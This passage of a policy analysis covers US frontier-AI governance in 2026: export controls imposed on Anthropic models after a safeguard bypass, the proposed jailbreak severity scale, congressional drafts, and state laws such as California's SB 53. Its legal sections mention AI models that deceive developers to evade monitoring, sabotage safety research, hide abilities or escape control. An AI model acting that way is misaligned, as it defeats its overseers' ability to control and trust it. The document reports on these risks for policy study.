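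In July, however, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny Amazon's role. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an assessment alarming enough to justify the order. Officials may have had other evidence or changed their minds, but Kessler's testimony doesn't settle the matter.

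The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said it exposed no capability that other public models lacked. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion to the report's contents.

The China explanation is weaker. The letter's legal grounds don't show that anyone in China had used the model, because section 744.22 covers the risk of diversion, whether or not any has occurred.

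The Pentagon dispute at least shows that parts of the government were willing to punish Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in late February and early March, after it refused to drop its limits on military use. A judge granted Anthropic a preliminary victory on 26 March (Faegre Drinker, 2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). NPR expected the government to fight the ruling (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

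Hegseth's open celebration of the export controls shows only that he welcomed them. A different department imposed them and then lifted them within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued. If the administration had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have had little reason to let the company back on the market so quickly. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic got into trouble for criticizing the government, not for its claims about dangerous models.

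Those claims may still have influenced how officials reacted to the bypass. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model*, a newsletter piece and not a strong source, paraphrases Sacks as arguing that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as something close to a cyberweapon, so by its own standard it had to fix any flaw in the public version. A policy expert told Fox Business that a company should expect a tough response if it leads the discussion of AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety problem. These comments suggest that the warnings made Anthropic's reply look careless, but that is an inference from what officials and observers said afterwards. OpenAI also came under pressure that month, although by the *Financial Times*'s count it had talked about risk far less.

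Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but he also wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's statement of 12 June also called for a transparent process set out in law. But the company received a private letter that, by its account, did not specify the danger. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted by Just Security, thought Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but that the government's action was still a serious escalation.

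### No sign of a framework level

There is no public sign that a company's framework level affected the decision. Fable 5 couldn't have crossed a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy, because the company had dropped that category in February. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity the same month, and the federal government apparently did not restrict the model. The NSA's threshold under the June order was still in preparation.

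The only threshold an official mentioned was Mythos itself. The official told Axios that models at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a poor threshold because it names a product without specifying which of its abilities matter. It also covers more models as competitors catch up.

According to Hoefer, the government never openly chose between two theories of control. Under the first, the marginal risk approach, it could restrict a model only if the model substantially expands what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models are already available. Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, works only under the first theory. The second is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what every other model can do, and it lets them act before an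 ability has spread too widely to contain. However, it could eventually apply to almost every leading model.

Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major laboratories. But there is no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Companies at least try to define this in their own frameworks, and the government could have started from those even if it didn't trust the companies to judge themselves.

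### Voluntary cooperation under pressure

The effect on other companies was immediate. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Wingrove and Metz report that the government had approved these partners. OpenAI, as quoted on Mondaq, said only that their participation had been "shared with the government". It called the arrangement a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks.

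No law required OpenAI to agree, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the path in the June order. One person familiar with the controls described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". The June order had expressly avoided creating a licensing regime, but the export controls gave its voluntary scheme much of the force of one, without the rules and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

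When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and misuse, assign staff to joint research, and provide computing power for government tests. These commitments extend nearly two years of testing with US agencies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also work with CAISI voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

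Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that unlocks one minor ability would rate much lower than one that lets beginners attack power grids. A shared scale might have narrowed the argument over Fable 5, though the two sides could still have disagreed about the scores.

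Customers and allies had a different worry, that the US government could suddenly cut off a model they depended on. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, thought this risk gave downloadable models a big advantage, because nobody can withdraw them once they have been downloaded. A week before the controls, a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to make sure that no vendor could disable an AI system they relied on. The government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

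The White House returned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company that ignored the auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty under the accord.

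### Congress and the state laws

Meanwhile, Congress was considering stronger rules. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers that have the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Licensed independent auditors with full access to staff, records and systems would check every six months whether the companies followed their frameworks. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

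The draft defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than Anthropic's first policy, which set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The draft would count a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. It would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

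In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This was the most contentious part. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. A March proposal by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that her draft would also require some AI providers to undergo audits for political bias, which is a different concern from catastrophic risk.

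Federal attempts to override state AI laws had already met resistance. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker, two federal agencies had not released documents expected under this campaign. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

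No federal bill on frontier models had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus that wants to help write AI bills and advise Congress after serious incidents. A group of business leaders called for the government to have the authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which is close to what Amodei had asked for in June.

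On 16 November the Commerce Department published an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Renting is also a form of remote access, but the department restricted it through a public rule rather than a private letter like the one that imposed the June controls on Anthropic.

Trahan is now reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not yet agreed to the changes. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

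## In what ways can a regulator take up a developer's framework?

A regulator that wants to use the companies' frameworks has roughly five options:

- require developers to publish a framework and follow it
- write the companies' risk categories into statute
- agree a detailed code with developers and supervise how they carry it out
- set official thresholds and approve models before release
- act against one model by order

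Governments can combine them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a published framework and also lists the risks it has to cover.

### A promise deleted the day before release

The options lead to very different results when a company drops a commitment. Suppose a company's framework promises that any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon (level T) will run behind a filter that checks every answer (safeguard S). Tests put its new model at level T, but the filter isn't ready, and the company deletes the promise the day before release.

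If the law requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, the regulator can punish a company that doesn't follow its own. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that SB 53 makes the commitments in a large developer's framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised that a model would have a filter, releasing the model without it would break such a law. But if the company deleted that promise before the release, it would still be following its framework.

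What the regulator can do therefore depends largely on how the law treats amendments. If the company only has to keep the current version online, the regulator can do nothing about the missing filter. If the company must also publish its reasons for a change, outsiders can object, but perhaps only after the release. If a weaker version takes effect only after, say, 60 days' notice, the old promise still applies on release day. The regulator might also find that the company made the change improperly. At Anthropic, for example, an executive who deleted a promise without the board's approval would break the policy. A legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would require every framework to describe the process for modifying it, which would at least let regulators check whether the company followed that process.

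A promise in a developer's voluntary policy may never have been enforceable. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI has a similar companion document. If a safeguard appeared only in the voluntary policy and the law covered only the compliance document, the company could delete the safeguard without legal consequence.

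Writing the risk categories into statute prevents a company from dropping one entirely. The company in the example could delete its filter, but it would still have to explain how it deals with biological weapons. The regulator could fine it for giving no explanation, but probably not for weakening its safeguards, unless the statute also set a standard for them. The protection is still useful because SB 53 requires large developers to keep managing the cyber, radiological and nuclear risks that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026.

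A supervised code goes further because it sets out in detail what the law's general duties mean in practice, and a company cannot delete the code's requirements from its own website. The regulator could ask for evidence that the model was safe enough without the filter. If the code asked only for "appropriate" safeguards, the two sides would have to argue about what that meant. The company might refuse to sign the code. Under the EU's version, according to Kodama and Chen, it would then have to prove another way that it complied with the law, and could expect more requests for information.

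If the regulator had to approve each model, the deletion would hardly matter, because the regulator would decide for itself where level T lies and could withhold approval until the filter worked. But it would need its own thresholds, tests and specialists, and harmless models might have to wait for approval too. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

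Anthropic's 2026 proposal includes a more limited version. An agency could block a developer's new models if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. One suggested safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. In the invented case, the agency would have to wait for an evaluator to conclude that the model was dangerous without its filter.

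An order against one model can take effect within hours and doesn't depend on what the company promised. CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two months later, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models under an untested reading of export law. A government could use such an order to bargain for a particular safeguard. But the order would not apply to the next company that deleted a similar promise, and developers could not know in advance what would trigger an order.

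### Lessons from meat plants and oil rigs

Regulators in other industries have long required companies to write their own safety plans. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare rules that require a particular technology, rules that limit a measurable result such as emissions, and rules that require a firm to identify its own hazards and plan for them. They call the third kind management-based regulation, and think it works best where firms differ widely or change quickly, so that no single technology suits them all, and where regulators can't easily measure the results.

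Frontier AI fits this description well. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for fixed rules to keep it on a safe path. They prefer a flexible "leash" that requires people in the company to keep watching for new risks. A more basic problem with catastrophic risks is that a regulator could measure the result only after a catastrophe had happened.

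The United States regulates meat plants this way. Inspectors used to examine carcasses mainly by sight and smell, which rarely reveal dangerous microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points where it could control them, and set a limit for each point. The plant must also check that it stays within those limits and plan what to do when it doesn't. It doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read its records, take samples and find the plan inadequate.

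These steps resemble the cycle in a tiered safety framework, but the department also set its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers. Regulators therefore need clear authority to add official thresholds to companies' plans.

There is some evidence that such rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states that required prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules. Massachusetts requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of their projects. But using fewer chemicals can save a company money, whereas delaying a model or blocking customers' questions usually costs money. In *Management-Based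 Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that the benefits were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on this approach.

Making firms carry out their plans creates a different problem, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a simple calculation. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is therefore worth $100,000 to it on average, and it will plan if that costs less. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000:

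0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

An AI company in this position would rather not find out whether its model has reached level T. It might test less thoroughly for T, define T so that few models reach it, or never promise safeguard S.

Coglianese and Lazer propose requiring firms both to plan and to carry out their plans, and making the planning open enough for regulators to check the data. Whistleblower protections, penalties for false data and independent measurements can all help. The penalties must also be large enough to change the firm's decision. If delaying a model would cost a company $50 million, a single $1 million fine gives it little reason to wait for the filter.

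The regulator also needs expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's auditors, which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the new plans, even though the department had inspectors in every plant. An AI regulator would have much the same problem if it could read a framework but couldn't assess the tests behind it. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may just "go through the motions" when they produce plans, so they want audits by regulators or other outsiders.

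Britain's offshore oil industry has a stricter system. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, the government required operators to write a safety case for each installation. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate, and must accept any material change before it takes effect. Under a similar rule, the AI company in the example could still have designed its own safeguards, but it would have needed the regulator's acceptance before weakening them, so it could not have deleted safeguard S overnight.

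A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft type had recently been completed. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that led to the crash. A company confident that its own model is safe could easily make the same mistake.

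### The case for borrowing, and its limits

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic proposed to legislators that the largest developers be required to publish a "Secure Development Framework" much like its own policy. Developers would also have to certify that they were complying with their framework and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. To exempt small companies, Anthropic suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital.

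The proposal would have stopped companies from withdrawing these disclosures as their models became more powerful, but companies could still have weakened the commitments in them. In the hypothetical case, the company could have published its shortened framework and truthfully certified that it was complying.

Anthropic opposed rigid standards because methods of testing models become outdated within months, as with the sixfold safety margin it had to abandon. But the freedom to remove outdated rules quickly also lets a company remove good ones. A law could let companies strengthen a safeguard immediately but require notice or approval before they weaken one. There would be disputes about which changes weaken a safeguard, though deleting safeguard S clearly would.

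Companies know their own systems best. Even METR needed internal data to judge how much AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. But the company that knows most about a danger may also have the most to lose by revealing it, so letting companies propose the rules makes more sense if someone else can see the evidence.

Critics worry that companies will promise less once their promises are enforceable. That could happen, but Anthropic's rewrite doesn't show that it has, despite its timing. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Anthropic, and less than two months later the company dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models. But by Karnofsky's account, the push for that change began seven months before California's governor signed the law.

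The risk categories a company chooses can also be a poor guide for legislators. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have required frameworks to cover at least CBRN weapons and misaligned models. Its June 2026 proposal prioritized biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A statute that copied the 2025 minimum would have left out cyberattacks less than a year before Mythos Preview made them a major concern.

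These lists also omit harms such as discrimination and large-scale manipulation. The omission may be reasonable, since a law on catastrophes doesn't have to cover everything AI can do, and other laws may deal with those harms. It becomes a problem if legislators treat the companies' list as a complete account of the dangers, or if a narrow law prevents others from filling the gaps.

Official thresholds can also become outdated, even when they don't come from companies. Several US bills use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above it, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all of which newer models had overtaken by then. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too short a list, because developers often keep their training figures secret and Anthropic has published a framework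 to comply with the law.

In its 2026 proposal, Anthropic set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and suggested that a threshold based on abilities might eventually work better. Under the EU's rules, regulators can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. This makes them less likely to miss a small but dangerous model, but it leaves companies less certain whether the rules apply to them.

### Who influenced whom?

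CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills (two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU code, the companies' Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

The texts differ much more in whom and what they cover, so two governments can require almost the same document from developers while regulating different models and dangers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. Current US bills generally call harm "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers risks to fundamental rights and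 large-scale manipulation, and its main compute threshold is a tenth of the usual American one.

CSIS concludes that governments and companies developed these ideas together, which it calls "coevolution". It points out that many people took part in several places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote a report on frontier AI for California's governor. The same few companies also commented on most of the proposals. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

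Williams and Freund give the companies more credit, calling the frameworks a foundation for these laws. This is their view rather than GovAI's, and they mention it only as background, without tracing how particular provisions moved from one document to another.

The dates suggest that the basic idea of a published safety framework came from the companies. CSIS treats President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, but Anthropic had published its policy the month before. The compute thresholds, however, came from governments. Most of the state bills use the figure from Biden's order, while Anthropic's levels depended on what a model could do. CSIS's account therefore fits the laws as a whole better than one that credits the companies, although the companies seem to have supplied the laws' central document.

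The similarity of the nine texts can't show who influenced whom. Anthropic wrote one of them, and the Seoul commitments probably came out of negotiations with companies. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' documents because Anthropic had written it to inform legislation, so the proposal was likely to resemble the bills.

The changes between drafts are better evidence of companies' influence. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Companies may have influenced these laws as much by opposing provisions as by supplying ideas. But they didn't always prevail. Illinois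 kept compulsory outside evaluation, and by June 2026 Anthropic itself was asking for it.

An early version of the RAISE Act would also have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in New York. Legislators removed that provision too, probably because of industry opposition and concern that such rules were too burdensome. The provision could have blocked the model's release in the invented case even after its developer had deleted the promise.

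## What have US states written into law, and what has followed?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law came first and is the only one that a company has yet been accused of breaking.

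### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed both houses of the California legislature in 2024. Part of it was close to what the leading companies had already promised. Mowshowitz writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

But the bill went well beyond company practice. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required developers to have a way to shut down their models and to undergo an outside audit every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Under their own frameworks, the companies decided which risks were acceptable and whether to have an outside audit.

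Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. His main objection, The Hill reported, was that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill might hold back useful innovation. Eight Californian members of Congress had written to him about the bill, calling the dangers it addressed "hypothetical".

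Newsom had a point about small models, since one trained only on genetic data could be dangerous. But the law he signed a year later has the same limitation as the bill he vetoed. It covers only models trained with enormous amounts of computing, and it places its main duties only on companies with high revenue. It differs from the bill mainly in how much it demands of those companies.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the new bill left out the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and an obstacle to releasing models openly.

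SB 53 lost more on its way through the legislature. One version required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the audits to start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final text dropped both the audits and the attorney general's power to write detailed rules. Late changes, recorded in the committee's September 2025 analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the reportable incidents mostly to cases of actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

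### Who has to do what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company must have used, or plan to use, that much computing itself, so the law does not cover a start-up that adapts another company's large model with little additional computing.

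A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers:

| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as its intended uses | Also the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, in summary |
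| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Make no materially misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how the company manages it | Also about whether it follows its framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Also provide an anonymous channel inside the company |
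| Pay civil penalties | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

Developers can meet the reporting duty with a system card, so the law now requires a document that companies were already publishing. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a promised filter the day before releasing a model and publish the change and its justification weeks after the release. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. A prosecutor could argue that the published version does, but no court has decided this.

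Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The maximum penalty equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a model runs for 100 days without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation or 100.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. News reports often mention only the deaths, but serious injuries count too. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

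- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The provision on cyberattacks is narrower than it looks. Read literally, it excludes attacks in which people supervise the model. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in a hospital network, directed it at every step and caused $2 billion in damage, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Yet help for human attackers is a large part of what OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers. The law also requires the damage to come from a single incident, which excludes a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each.

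The definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, as well as unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either kills or injures someone. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

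The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### What California borrowed and what it left out

SB 53's preamble openly credits the companies, stating that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. It adds that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. A comparison of the wording shows which parts of those commitments survived:

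| Company framework | SB 53 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Describe how the company approaches "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | No level of risk that the company must achieve |
| OpenAI, High: meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats | "Expert-level assistance" with such weapons | The statute describes the quality of the help, but not who receives it or how much it improves their chances |
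| Anthropic, 2023: compare the model with search engines and textbooks, not with other language models | Disregard information publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model" | Almost none |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training or delay release if safeguards are inadequate | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" | No duty to wait |

The third row is the closest match, though legislators may have thought of the rule independently.

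The statute's most important omission is that it doesn't set any threshold levels for dangerous abilities. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, and it may use "multiple-tiered thresholds" but doesn't have to. One company could activate its safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 2%, while another could wait until half of all novices succeed. Both would have described a threshold, and if both followed their frameworks, the attorney general could hardly sue the second company for having a bad framework.

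SB 53 lets companies choose both the condition and the consequence in their if-then commitments. The law still has some force because it requires large developers to put commitments in writing, even if they never made any voluntarily, and penalizes them for breaking those commitments. But it gives them little reason to promise much.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its basic design is similar to that of California's SB 53, which Governor Kathy Hochul used as a model when negotiating the final version. When she signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for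 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. California divides the work among an emergency agency that receives reports, a technology department that recommends updates to the definitions, and an attorney general who can sue. None of them is mainly responsible for reading the frameworks and checking whether they make sense. But an office that did this would need technical staff and would compete with AI companies to hire them.

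Illinois goes further on outside checks, with a law, SB 315, that will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. That is two years earlier than the audits California considered and dropped. Since the same few companies sell their models in all three states, an audit in Illinois could reveal problems that matter to the attorneys general of California and New York. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors assess the quality of a company's framework or only check that the company followed it.

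The supply of auditors is another problem, and two California bills from 2025 tried to address it. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against certain lawsuits. This could have rewarded companies for accepting outside review, but it would also have tempted them to seek the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Similar rules could help Illinois, because a compulsory audit has little value if the company can choose an auditor that depends on it for business.

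### Two documents at one company

Large developers responded to SB 53 partly by writing new documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published its counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

The two Anthropic documents also define catastrophic risk differently. The first version of the voluntary policy set its threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, much higher than the threshold in California's SB 53. It also counted only harm that the model caused directly, whereas SB 53 includes harm to which the model materially contributed. A cyberattack that did $5 billion in damage would far exceed the legal threshold without coming close to the one in Anthropic's first policy.

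Companies have good reasons to keep the documents separate. In a voluntary policy, a company can include ambitious plans it may not achieve, such as the security projects in Anthropic's roadmap. If it could be fined for every missed plan, its lawyers would probably remove them. Separate documents also let the company use its own definition of a catastrophe without matching the one in every state.

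The disadvantage is that readers may assume the law enforces the better-known document. For example, the promise to hold back unsafe models that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was part of its voluntary policy.

Still, SB 53 may partly apply to the voluntary document even if it is kept separate. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If a company wrote in its voluntary policy that a filter checked every answer about pathogens, and no such filter existed, the attorney general could argue that the statement broke the law. The statute allows a defence for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This protects honest predictions that turn out wrong, but a company would struggle to use it if it knew the filter didn't exist.

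### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's framework called for safeguards for models with High cyber abilities, in case a model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. OpenAI repeated the argument from its system card that the ambiguous rule was meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

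OpenAI's position has two weak points. First, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought they weren't ambiguous at all. Second, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks without help.

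Neither point proves a breach. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the rule, it would still have to decide whether the company had judged the model correctly under that reading. A framework that leaves this judgement to the company's experts may require only that the experts made it. If the court rejected OpenAI's reading, good faith might not help the company much, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework.

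OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by clarifying the rule in its framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it put the clarification in the model's system card. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company need only adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary and be honest about whether it follows the plan.

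The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the complaint. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026.

### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

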